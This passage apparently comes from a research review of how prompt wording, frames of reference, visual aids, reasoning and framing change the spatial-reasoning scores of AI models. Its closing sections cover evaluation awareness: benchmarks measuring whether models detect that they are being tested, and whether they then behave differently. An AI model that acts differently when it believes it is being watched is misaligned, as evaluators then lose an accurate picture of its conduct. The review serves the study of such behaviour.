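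The aids build on one another, and each makes explicit something the task requires, so Kaesberg and colleagues do not attribute the 34 points to poor perception and the remaining failures to poor planning. The coordinates may also help a model report its path. A model could see exactly where its path should run and still fail because it numbered the cells wrongly.

A further test suggests that misnumbering is common. The researchers added grid lines and left a blank margin where the row and column numbers would go. The largest model scored 4.4%, down from 15.8% with grid lines alone. Across the three strongest models, 17–46% of the start and end points were one cell off, compared with 4–5% when the margin contained the numbers. The models had apparently counted the empty margin as part of the board.

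Planning remained hard even with the fullest set of aids, and accuracy still fell steadily as the puzzles got harder. Two of the weaker models stayed below 1% on every drawing, whereas people solve 98% of the puzzles. A clearer drawing helps only if the model can do the rest of the task, so a model that doesn't improve may still not have seen the original clearly.

### Harder views with the same plan

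*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on tasks in a simulated 3D world. In one task, the model has to guide an awkwardly shaped block through holes in a series of walls. It looks at images, moves a camera to see more, and gives commands to shift and turn the block. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finishes with few moves and collisions.

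Six kinds of spatial task each came in an easier and a harder version that could be solved with the same plan. The harder version might hide part of the scene behind panels, turn a track out of line with the grid, or require commands in terms of the moving object's own axes. The models' average score fell from 26.2 on the easier versions to 13.7 on the harder ones. Because the plan had not changed, Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss came from perception and from converting between coordinate systems.

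This is plausible, but some of the harder versions also supplied less information. For example, the program might report only that a move had "stopped early", without numerical details. The model then had to learn more by trial and error, which tests problem-solving as well as perception. The effect was also uneven, with scores rising in 20 of the 60 comparisons between the two versions.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues tested seven models on eight tasks, first giving them only a plan and then the plan with the objects' exact positions as text.

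| | No help | Plan | Plan and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, three strongest models | 65.1 | 80.3 | 96.6 |
| Collisions per run | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Score, four weaker models | 10.9 | 35.3 | 81.8 |
| Collisions per run | 21.5 | 28.0 | 4.6 |

The plan raised scores without reducing collisions, so the models still had trouble carrying it out. Nearly all of that trouble disappeared once they had the positions. For the weaker models, about 90% of the gain from the plan came from a maze and a gear puzzle, where the main difficulty is finding the right sequence or arrangement.

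These results are strong evidence that locating objects was a major obstacle. They do not separate the effect of planning from that of perception, because no model received the positions without the plan. The strongest models might have worked out the plan themselves from exact positions, so supplying it may have added little. The models could also use the positions to calculate each move, so the positions helped with control as well as perception.

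Removing the images had little effect on three of the construction and manipulation tasks. The three strongest models succeeded in 8 of 9 runs with images and 7 of 9 without, because blocked moves revealed where the obstacles were. A model can therefore score well on a visual task without relying on the images.

### One goal in three wordings

*Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that control a simulated robot arm. Each model received the same goal in three wordings, and the researchers reset the robot and objects to identical positions before each attempt.

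In one scene, the direct instruction was "Place the mustard bottle on the table to the right of the raisin box". The target-first wording told the robot to move the bottle so that it was to the right of the box, and the reference-first wording told it to move the bottle so that the box was to the left of the bottle. The study covered 12 goals from eight starting positions each, for a total of 864 runs.

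The robots achieved the arrangement 12.2 percentage points more often with the target-first wording than with the reference-first wording (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). This understates the relative difference, because three of the 12 goals were already true at the start and counted as successes under every wording. On the other nine goals, according to the published counts, the robots succeeded in 74 of 216 runs with the direct wording, 62 with target-first and 31 with reference-first.

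The effect varied between goals. Robots put the mustard to the right of the box in 20 of 24 runs with the target-first wording and in 2 of 24 with the reference-first wording. In a scene with a cube and a bowl, the two wordings had equal totals because opposite effects cancelled out. The target-first wording did better when the cube had to go to the left of the bowl or in front of it, and the reference-first wording did better when the cube had to go behind it.

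Some of that last advantage may come from the scoring rule, which checks only the objects' positions relative to each other. In one run, the robot put the cube "behind the bowl" by moving the bowl. The arrangement also has to last only one second to count. Across all the wordings, the success rate was 43.2% under this rule but 21.8% when the arrangement had to hold at the end of the run.

Abbas and colleagues also tested the language part of each system without the robot, asking it to identify the object to move, the reference object and the relation between them. FLUX 3 Action's language model got all ten target-first instructions right but only four of the ten reference-first ones, reversing the relation in the other six. Misunderstanding the instruction could therefore explain some of that robot's failures. This explanation is less likely for Cosmos3 Nano, whose language model got every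 instruction right in both wordings when given only text. On the same goals, excluding those already met, Nano's robot succeeded in 27 of 56 target-first runs and 13 of 56 reference-first runs. Adding images to the language test introduced a few reference-first errors, so the problem may arise when the model combines the instruction with the images.

### Whose left?

The two descriptions of the mustard bottle are equivalent only if "left" and "right" mean the same thing in both. Abbas and colleagues defined them using a frame of reference, or system of directions, based on the robot's position. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of frame: relative frames, which depend on a viewer; intrinsic frames, which depend on an object's own front and back; and absolute frames, such as compass directions.

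Suppose you are looking north at a person who is facing you, and a ball lies to the west of them. The answer to "Where is the ball?" depends on the frame of reference, and so does how that answer changes when someone moves.

| | From your viewpoint | From the person's own | By the compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left | Right | West |
| You walk round to the other side | Right | Right | West |
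| You stay put and the person turns round | Left | Left | West |

Replacing "your left" with "the person's left" therefore changes the problem, much as replacing "is longer" with "looks longer" does. Swapping the objects can also change it. From a fixed viewpoint, "Anna is to the left of Ben" means the same as "Ben is to the right of Anna". But if Anna and Ben stand side by side facing opposite ways, each can be on the other's left.

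Translation raises the same difficulty because speakers of different languages prefer different spatial frames of reference. Even an accurate word-for-word translation could lead readers to a different answer unless the question specifies the frame.

Naming the frame does not guarantee that a model will use it. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, showed models two photographs of a person who had turned their head, and asked which way the person had turned. One version of the question asked for the direction from the viewer's perspective and the other from the person's own. The paper reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. With two possible answers,

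κ = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 97% accurate from the viewer's perspective (kappa 0.94) but 17% accurate from the person's own (kappa −0.66). A model that could not detect the turn would score about 50% on both. Scoring far below 50% suggests that Gemini usually detected the turn correctly but answered from the wrong perspective. An evaluator who asked only about the person's own perspective could easily have concluded that Gemini could not detect rotation.

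People had the opposite tendency, scoring about 80% for the person's own perspective and 62% for the viewer's. GPT-5 scored similarly on both, at 78% and 81%, so not all models have the preference for the viewer's perspective.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models gave matching answers to equivalent questions, such as which of two objects is on the left and which is on the right. They counted a pair as consistent if the model got both questions right or both wrong. GPT-5 was consistent on 97.1% of pairs and the least consistent model on 11.1%. Guessing would produce about 50%, so the models with the lowest scores probably followed a fixed pattern. For example, a model that always named the same object would get one question right in every pair and score 0%.

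### The same task as text and as an image

Replacing the picture with text changes the presentation more drastically. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* with SPACE, a benchmark based on psychological tests of spatial ability, using grids of characters to show where things are. The best models at the time were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the comparison shows what evaluators have to match between the picture and text versions.

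GPT-4o averaged 65.2% on the text versions of the small-scale tasks and 40.1% on the image versions. These averages do not cover the same problems. One task had no text version, and the text was substantially easier in three others. In mental rotation, for instance, the pictures showed three-dimensional shapes and the text showed flat ones. Averaging only the six tasks that Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe as closely matched gives a fairer comparison:

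| | All tasks, images | All tasks, text | Matched tasks, images | Matched tasks, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.1 | 65.2 | 42.6 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8 | 64.5 | 49.3 | 71.3 |

The gap between text and picture scores is slightly larger on the matched tasks, so the easier text versions do not explain it. Those models did better on the same spatial problems when they did not have to work out the layout from a picture.

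Text made some problems harder for people. SPACE also tests knowledge of an environment by showing a walk through it as a series of small maps, then asking about directions, distances and the overall layout. People averaged 88% on these three tasks when the maps were images and 70% when they were grids of characters, while GPT-4o's average rose from 32% to 36%. The gap therefore shrank from 57 points to 34, mostly because people did worse with text.

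In the newer SPaRC results, the three strongest models solved more puzzles from text than from the original drawings, but fewer from text than from the drawings with the most help. Comparing one text version with one drawing therefore can't show that images are harder than text in general, because the result depends a lot on how good the drawing is.

Evaluators can also keep the picture and put one fact into words. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the model sees two objects from the front and has to say which would be closer to someone looking from the back. Claude Sonnet 4 was right every time when the prompt stated which object was in front, but only about 57% of the time when it had to get this from the picture. It could reverse the relation but had trouble reading it from the image. Some small models got fewer than 10% right even when told which object was in front, as would happen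 if they repeated the stated relation without reversing it.

Imagining another viewpoint in more complicated scenes remains difficult when the scenes are described in text. Pan and colleagues described household rooms entirely in words and tested 13 language models. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of questions about single objects but only about 23% of those that required a change of viewpoint or direction. In a pilot study with the same text, people got none of the viewpoint questions right in any of eight languages. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the load on working memory, since a reader has to remember a layout that a picture would show.

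## What asking for reasoning or pictures does to spatial scores

A model can also put a spatial problem into words itself, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Evaluators influence how much it writes, through the reasoning-effort setting or an instruction such as "think step by step", and some also ask it to draw. These choices can raise or lower a spatial score enough to change which of two models scores higher, or whether a model outscores people.

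### Pictures built from letters

If you imagine a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, its straight side is at the bottom and its curve is on top. Attaching a capital J to the middle of the straight side makes a shape like an umbrella, with the D as the canopy and the J as the handle.

This item comes from a 1989 experiment by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) tested models and people on 12 items from that experiment and 48 new ones, including one in which an S, a C, a line and a D form a computer mouse. People seem to need a mental picture to solve these items, while the models received only text.

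One hundred people each heard recorded instructions for 15 items and had to imagine the shapes without drawing them. Many items have more than one reasonable answer, so other people looked at a drawing of the finished shape and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer described it. Their average rating counted for half of the score, and the researchers' own ratings for the other half.

| | Average rating |
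|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 2.04 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 2.53 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| People | 2.85 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 2.97 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |

How GPT-5 compares with people on this task therefore depends on its effort setting. It scored well below them at minimal effort, about the same at medium and well above them at high. Its lead at high effort is statistically significant, as is Gemini 3 Pro's lead. McCarty and Morales also count o3 as better than people, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the 0.0028 threshold they set to allow for 18 comparisons.

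Neither high nor minimal effort closely matches what the people did, so it isn't clear which setting makes the comparison fair. The people could replay the instructions but had to keep the shape in their heads. GPT-5 could write long notes as it worked at high effort, but very few at minimal effort.

McCarty and Morales take the benefit of longer reasoning as a sign that language alone may be enough for a task that psychologists thought required pictures. That would reopen the debate over the nature of mental images. But a higher effort setting gives a model more computation as well as more text, and its internal activity might still represent the layout in a picture-like way.

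In the drawing version, o3 had to use OpenAI's image generator to produce an image at each step and modify it at the next. Its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77, and raising the reasoning effort from medium to high no longer made any difference. McCarty and Morales suspect that the generator had trouble combining shapes. A mistake in one picture can also carry over to the next, so this version tested the generator along with o3. Drawing made no significant difference to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, but both already scored about 2 without it, so their scores could not have fallen much.

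### When reasoning lowers the score

When the problem is in a picture, reasoning in text often makes the answers worse. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested 17 models on 13 datasets and found that step-by-step prompts consistently lowered spatial scores. Models trained for reasoning often did worse than the models they were built from.

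The effect can differ between tasks within one benchmark. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short, silent film clips. In the interaction task, the model must identify which of two people is talking, which is listening and what else each is doing. In the gaze task, it must say which of them, if either, is watching someone. The researchers compared three prompts, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or a plan first.

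| | Direct | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, Qwen3.5-27B | 76.4% | 60.8% | 39.6% |
| Interaction, Qwen3.5-4B | 66.8% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Interaction, InternVL3.5-4B | 46.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gaze, Qwen3.5-27B | 39.6% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| Gaze, Qwen3.5-4B | 33.6% | 40.8% | 42.4% |
| Gaze, InternVL3.5-4B | 23.6% | 25.2% | 34.0% |

Each task had 250 questions. When asked for a plan, Qwen3.5-27B answered 92 fewer questions correctly on interactions and 16 more on gaze. The loss is far too large to be due to chance. The gain is less certain, although both reasoning prompts raised the gaze scores of all three models.

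The token limit changed along with the prompt. The models could write up to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a direct answer and up to 512 with the reasoning prompts. Faure and colleagues used a program to extract an option letter from every reply, but they do not report how many replies reached the limit. A reply that was cut off might mention several options without choosing one, and the program could then have extracted the wrong letter. This would probably happen most often when the model had to write a plan before solving the problem, and Qwen3.5-27B's interaction score fell furthest with that prompt. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much of the loss came from the reasoning itself.

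### Permission to write

Telling a model to reason is different from letting it write out its reasoning before it answers. Jia, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSpatial*, tested several combinations of instructions and answer formats on a benchmark of spatial questions about images. One format allowed only an option letter, and another allowed any text as long as the last line gave the answer. The researchers used the second format with no reasoning instruction, with "think step by step", and with a four-step guide that told the model to identify the objects, break down the question, reason about it and choose an option.

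| | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Free to write, no reasoning instruction | 48.9% | 41.5% |
| Free to write, "think step by step" | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Free to write, four-step guide | 49.8% | 40.1% |

Allowing GPT-4.1-mini to write more than a letter raised its score by almost 10 points, and telling it to reason added about 1. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored highest when it could give only a letter. The small Qwen model therefore beat GPT-4.1-mini by about 5 points in the letter-only format but lost to it by about 10 with the four-step guide.

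Some of GPT-4.1-mini's gain may have come from the scoring. In the letter-only format, it scored 12.6% on pattern recognition, while guessing would have scored about 21%. A score this far below chance suggests that the model followed a misleading pattern or that the scoring program misread its replies.

Jia and colleagues noticed that some models were sensitive to the system prompt, and they tuned their prompts repeatedly to measure each model's "actual capability" without prompt bias. This is a form of elicitation, but a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. For their main results, they chose the four-step guide, which gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B the lowest of its four scores above. They published the final prompts in full, but not the versions they rejected or the questions they used for tuning. If they tuned on the test questions, the scores could be too high, especially for the models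 they used while tuning.

*From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) takes the opposite approach, limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,024 tokens of thinking and setting GPT-5 Mini to low effort in its main evaluation. The paper argues that longer reasoning strengthens the influence of language habits, so a cap gives a better view of the model's immediate perception. But a low-effort score still depends partly on reasoning, because a model may see a scene accurately and fail a question that takes several steps to work out.

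### Can words replace the picture?

One explanation for these mixed results is that reasoning in text helps only when words can capture the part of the picture that matters. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, tested this by asking models to count up to eight shapes. A model can list separate shapes of different colours as "the red one, the blue one", but it is much harder to refer to each shape when they overlap and are all the same colour. The researchers also asked models whether two rotated letters were the same or mirror images, which is difficult to work out in words.

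| | Direct answer | Step by step | Reasoning models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting separate shapes, different colours | 91.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Counting overlapping shapes, different colours | 61.7% | 61.1% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Counting overlapping shapes, same colour | 43.9% | 41.3% | 43.9% | 69.9% |
| Comparing rotated letters | 56.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% | 79.6% |

Text helped most where the shapes were easiest to name, and it did little or nothing for the same-coloured overlapping shapes or the rotated letters. Budny and colleagues say that reasoning models did not do significantly better on overlapping shapes, but they report a gain of 10 points when the colours differed. That gain supports their explanation, because the colours give the model a way to refer to each shape. Better vision might also have contributed, since the reasoning models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and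 Claude Opus 4, while the first two columns come from four other models. But better vision should also have helped with the same-coloured shapes, where the scores were identical.

A second explanation is that once a model has written, for example, that the circle is in front of the square, it may answer from that sentence and stop using the picture. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, tested this mainly by showing models pictures of two overlapping shapes and asking which was in front.

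On a collection of spatial questions, step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Much of the loss came from one set of drawings in which the front shape was always the larger one. Without that set, three models lost accuracy and one gained. When Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +0.7 points. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The losses therefore came from what the models wrote, not from the length of the text or the picture being too far back in the prompt.

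To find out whether a model was still using the picture, Zhang kept its written reasoning, removed the concluding sentence and swapped the picture for a twin in which the other shape was in front. Zhang measured the effect of the swap as

image effect = P(answer A | original) − P(answer A | twin),

where A is the right answer for the original picture. An effect of 100 points means that the answer always follows the picture, and 0 means that the picture makes no difference. For Molmo-7B-D, the effect was 76.5 points when it answered directly but only 8.9 after its own reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 62.3 to 8.4. Some of the other models had little to lose. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's effect was only 3.0 points when it answered directly, so it had hardly used this feature of the picture in the first place.

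Relying on the text does harm only if the text is wrong or the model misuses it. Among 3,014 questions that models answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly after reasoning, the reasoning ended in a false statement about the shapes in 57% of cases. In another 24%, the statement was true but the model picked the wrong option. Writing also weakened a tendency to treat the lower shape as the closer one in all 13 open models tested, which raised the scores of several models that had relied on it.

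The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different results when someone corrects the text. Correcting it should help little if words cannot express what matters, but should fix the problem if the model is relying on a false sentence. When Zhang changed the first claim in the reasoning to the true relation, five of six models scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly, while the sixth, Molmo, scored 12 points lower. For most of these models, then, words could express "in front of" well enough, and the problem was that the models had written the wrong relation.

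The rotated-letter results are harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed at about 57% with or without step-by-step reasoning. The models may have ignored what they had written, or they may have replaced a poor visual judgment with an equally poor verbal one. Zhang's swap could distinguish these possibilities. An evaluator would keep the model's reasoning about a pair of letters and replace one letter with its mirror image. If the answer changed as often as it did without the reasoning, the model had ignored the reasoning, and if it changed less often, the model had relied on the reasoning instead of the picture.

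Reasoning did not lower the scores of the six closed models that Zhang tested. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the swapped picture even when it contradicted their own earlier text, and at least Opus and Astra reasoned again before answering. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed the text, but Zhang ran them with reasoning turned off, so the difference may come from that setting rather than from the models.

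### Supplying a method or supplying information

Telling a model to "think step by step" suggests a method but gives no information about the picture, so if the score rises, the model must still have extracted the visual facts itself. Telling it "The cat is to the left of the dog" supplies a fact it would otherwise have to get by looking, and some of the credit for any resulting improvement belongs to whoever or whatever supplied that fact.

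*When More Is Less* (Akasaka and Han, 2026) tested both kinds of help with three small models from 2024 on VSR, a benchmark covering 66 kinds of spatial relation, and EmbSpatial, which uses cluttered scenes. Brief instructions to reason step by step raised scores on EmbSpatial by up to 12.2 points and lowered them on VSR by up to 2.0.

Akasaka and Han think that reasoning helps when the facts are clear and makes errors worse when the facts are ambiguous. In one of their examples, a teddy bear is on the cat's left but appears on the right of the picture. The model reasoned that the bear was on the right and therefore could not be on the left, which does not follow unless both directions use the same frame of reference. This explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways that could also explain the opposite effects. By 2025, the stronger models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had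 passed 90% on EmbSpatial.

Akasaka and Han took their hints from other vision programs, which estimated where the objects were, how far away they were and which way they faced. A single well-chosen hint raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points. Hints in words, such as "close" or "far", worked better than the corresponding numbers, and raw depths and angles lowered most models' scores. Faure and colleagues found a similar difference with newer models. When they asked what a person was doing, describing that person as "the second person from the left" instead of giving coordinates raised accuracy by 5.6 to 13.3 points.

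Adding more hints generally made the answers worse. Akasaka and Han attribute this to overload, but they added the hints in order of how well each had worked alone, starting with the best. Prompts with more hints therefore also included weaker ones, and a random order would have separated the two effects. Akasaka and Han also added general statements about the objects from a database of commonsense knowledge. Closely related statements helped, but loosely related ones could lower accuracy below what the models achieved with no help.

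On OmniSpatial, giving models a list of the objects in each picture and their positions helped slightly more than instructing them to reason. Jia and colleagues produced the list with a separate program, and it raised the scores of GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B by 1.6, 1.8 and 2.9 points. Reasoning instructions raised the first two models' scores by at most 1 point and lowered Qwen's by about 1. Scores typically varied by about a point between runs, so only Qwen's gain from the list is clearly larger than that variation.

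Extra pictures can also help. When Jia and colleagues added six computer-generated views of each scene, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B each gained 2 points on questions about other viewpoints. The views came from a program that estimates a scene's three-dimensional shape, so they included estimates of parts of the scene that the original picture did not show.

Image tools produced a much larger gain. On the harder rotated letters, Budny and colleagues found that reasoning models scored 48.4%, people 75.2%, and o3 88.8% when it could crop and rotate the pictures. o3 did worse in the umbrella task when it had to draw, but that task required it to create each picture from a description rather than turn an existing one by an exact angle. The tools did not help with overlapping shapes of the same colour, which o3 counted correctly only 10% of the time, because cropping cannot separate them.

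The rotation tool gave o3 a method, and o3 still had to decide how far to turn the letters and compare the results. But the tool also did the mental rotation that the task was designed to test. The 88.8% score is good evidence that o3 can solve the problem with a tool, but little evidence of whether it can rotate a shape without one.

Similarly, a hint can give away the answer. If a question asks whether the cat is to the left of the dog and the hint says that it is, the model only has to read the hint. An evaluator can check for this by giving each question a hint written for a different picture. General advice should work just as well after the swap, but a hint that had been supplying the answer should now lead the model to the wrong one.

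## Telling a model what is expected, what is at stake or that it is being tested

Evaluators can add phrases to a prompt that give neither a method nor a fact about the problem, such as "please", "you are an expert" or "this is a high-stakes test". Intons-Peterson's imagery experiments showed that an experimenter's expectations can change people's scores even when the problem stays the same. Researchers have tried many such phrases on language models, mostly with text questions.

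### Politeness, roles and rewards

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. The model scored 80.8% when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference of only two questions.

In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) asked GPT-4o each question in a hard science benchmark 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". Accuracy on some individual questions differed by up to 60 percentage points. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, because the standard error of the difference between two sets of 100 answers is at most 7 points. But "please" did better on some questions and "I order" on others, and the differences balanced out over the whole benchmark.

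This cancelling depends on the number of questions. If a change of wording shifts the accuracy on each question up or down at random, with a standard deviation of s, then the average over n questions shifts with a standard deviation of

s/√n.

If s is 15 points, that is about 2 points for 50 questions and 0.6 points for 570. A 50-question test could therefore easily show a gap of 4 points between the best and worst of five tones, even if no tone were better in general.

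The gap between polite and rude prompts disappeared in a larger test. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) tested four models with 570 questions and seven tones. GPT-4o scored 88.5% with very polite prompts and 88.2% with very rude ones. Its scores varied by 1.2 points across the seven tones, and no model's varied by more than 3 points.

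The length of the answers varied much more with tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 80% more when the prompt was polite than when it was neutral. But the neutral prompt also asked for a single letter and the rude ones asked for no extra text, so those instructions, rather than tone, may explain most of the difference.

The two rude prompts also called the questions "basic" or "trivial", so they come close to testing the effect of telling a model that a task is easy. Compared with the neutral prompt, they lowered the scores of the two Gemini models by 2.3 to 3.0 points and raised those of the two OpenAI models by 0.3 to 1.2. Because the same prompts also demanded a quick answer, these changes cannot be attributed to the claim that the task was easy. A search of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no test of that claim alone, or of telling a model that models usually fail the task.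 Besides encouraging or discouraging the model, the second statement would hint that the obvious answer is wrong.

Other social framings have had similarly small or inconsistent effects on accuracy:

- **Rudeness:** Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested three models on six subjects. Rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but the effects mostly lost significance when the researchers combined subjects.
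- **Emotion:** Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing the user's feelings before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed little. It varied more on questions about social situations, where feelings are more relevant.
- **Expert roles:** *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes the effects on accuracy as small, different from question to question and hard to predict. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed.
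- **Rewards:** *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested older models with offers of a tip of up to $1,000 and with a refusal to tip, which made little difference to overall accuracy.
- **Encouragement:** *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) found that encouragement steadily raised models' ratings of their own ability, while the effect of criticism depended on its wording. A higher self-rating does not mean more correct answers.

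Effects on single questions may be partly predictable. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which improved accuracy more reliably than using the same emotion throughout. Politeness may also matter more for the quality of longer replies. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that politeness improved average response quality by up to 11%, but not consistently across languages or models.

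Effects are much larger when the prompt includes a suggested answer. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student mentioned an answer while asking for help. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the student's answer was correct and fell by 15 when it was wrong, while larger models generally changed less. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that one way of phrasing a wrong opinion reduced accuracy to 5% on the hardest questions and 57% on the easiest. These responses are penetrable in Pylyshyn's sense, because they move toward the answer that the statement implies. "Please" implies no particular answer, so there is no reason to expect it to shift responses in a consistent direction.

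### High stakes and exam-like prompts

Statements about the stakes have also had little effect on accuracy. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) warned three small models that they were taking a high-stakes test and that their answers would be "closely scrutinised for errors". Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and the warning never changed a score by more than 2.2 points. When Kumar and Dobariya threatened to wipe the model's environment if it answered wrongly, accuracy was between 1.6 points lower and 0.9 points higher than with the neutral prompt.

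*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared exam-like prompts with everyday ones on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The exam-like prompts lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, but accuracy gains were limited or inconsistent. Some of the extra length is expected because these prompts asked the model to show its work.

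Ahmed and colleagues also tested prompts that praised caution or competence. Praising caution made confident wrong answers less common and modestly raised accuracy at high reasoning effort, while praising competence produced shorter, riskier answers. These effects look partly like a change in the response criterion, meaning how readily the model commits to an answer.

None of these experiments used pictures. The same literature search found no controlled test of whether stated expectations, stakes or test labels change accuracy on spatial or visual tasks. Watanabe and colleagues tried 390 preambles covering personas and circumstances, but on only one picture. *ESC* (2026) gave vision-language models emotional feedback on their answers and found a difference of 18.3 points between the best and worst kinds of feedback. But the paper acknowledges that it did not compare this feedback with an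 equally long and explicit instruction without emotional content.

The small effects on text questions may not carry over to pictures. *Tinted Frames* (2026) found that rewording an open question as a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question changed models' answers most in tasks such as counting and spatial relations. It varied the answer format rather than the stated expectation, but it suggests that some framings affect certain visual tasks more than others. A direct test would show models the same drawings with statements of equal length, such as "most models get this right", "most models get this wrong" and a neutral remark. It would also use several sizes of difference between the lines, to tell whether a statement changed a model's sensitivity to the difference or its preferred answer.

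### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model may classify a prompt as a test even if the evaluator hasn't labelled it as one, or has written "this is not a test". *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were in real use still classified 15–55% of cases as evaluations.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to consider that possibility. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measures the ability. It contains 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The model reads each record and answers up to five yes-or-no questions about whether the record came from a test. The record's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

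Li and colleagues summarise the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

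These scores also depend on framing. Asking every model the same questions lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.08, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the records to find the best questions for each model. Every model that judged the real conversations rated those produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and the identity of the AI in the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Researchers who take their real conversations from one AI and their tests from another could therefore mistake a difference in writing style for evaluation awareness.

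*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) found that some models rely heavily on format to recognize tests. Of the 37 open models studied, 24 detected tests better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. When a benchmark-like format appeared equally in prompts from tests and from real use, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had been classifying nearly everything in a benchmark format as a test, fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

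Researchers search a model's written reasoning for remarks that the conversation might be a test. This shows how often the model considers the possibility unprompted, which asking it directly does not. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over training. The true rate of awareness could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

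*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found substantially higher rates of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 on traditional, handcrafted tests than in real use. Rates in simulations of real use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Some apparent false alarms in real use occurred when people were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

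The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, afterwards gives the model a record of what it did and asks whether the record came from an evaluation (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). This resembles Orne's suggestion of asking subjects what they thought an experiment was about. It has a similar weakness, because the question may give the model the idea that it was being evaluated.

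### Does detecting a test change what a model does?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of how well models detect tests, how their behaviour changes and how far researchers can control that behaviour from inside the model. Only 1 of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant, so a model that detects tests well will not necessarily behave differently in them.

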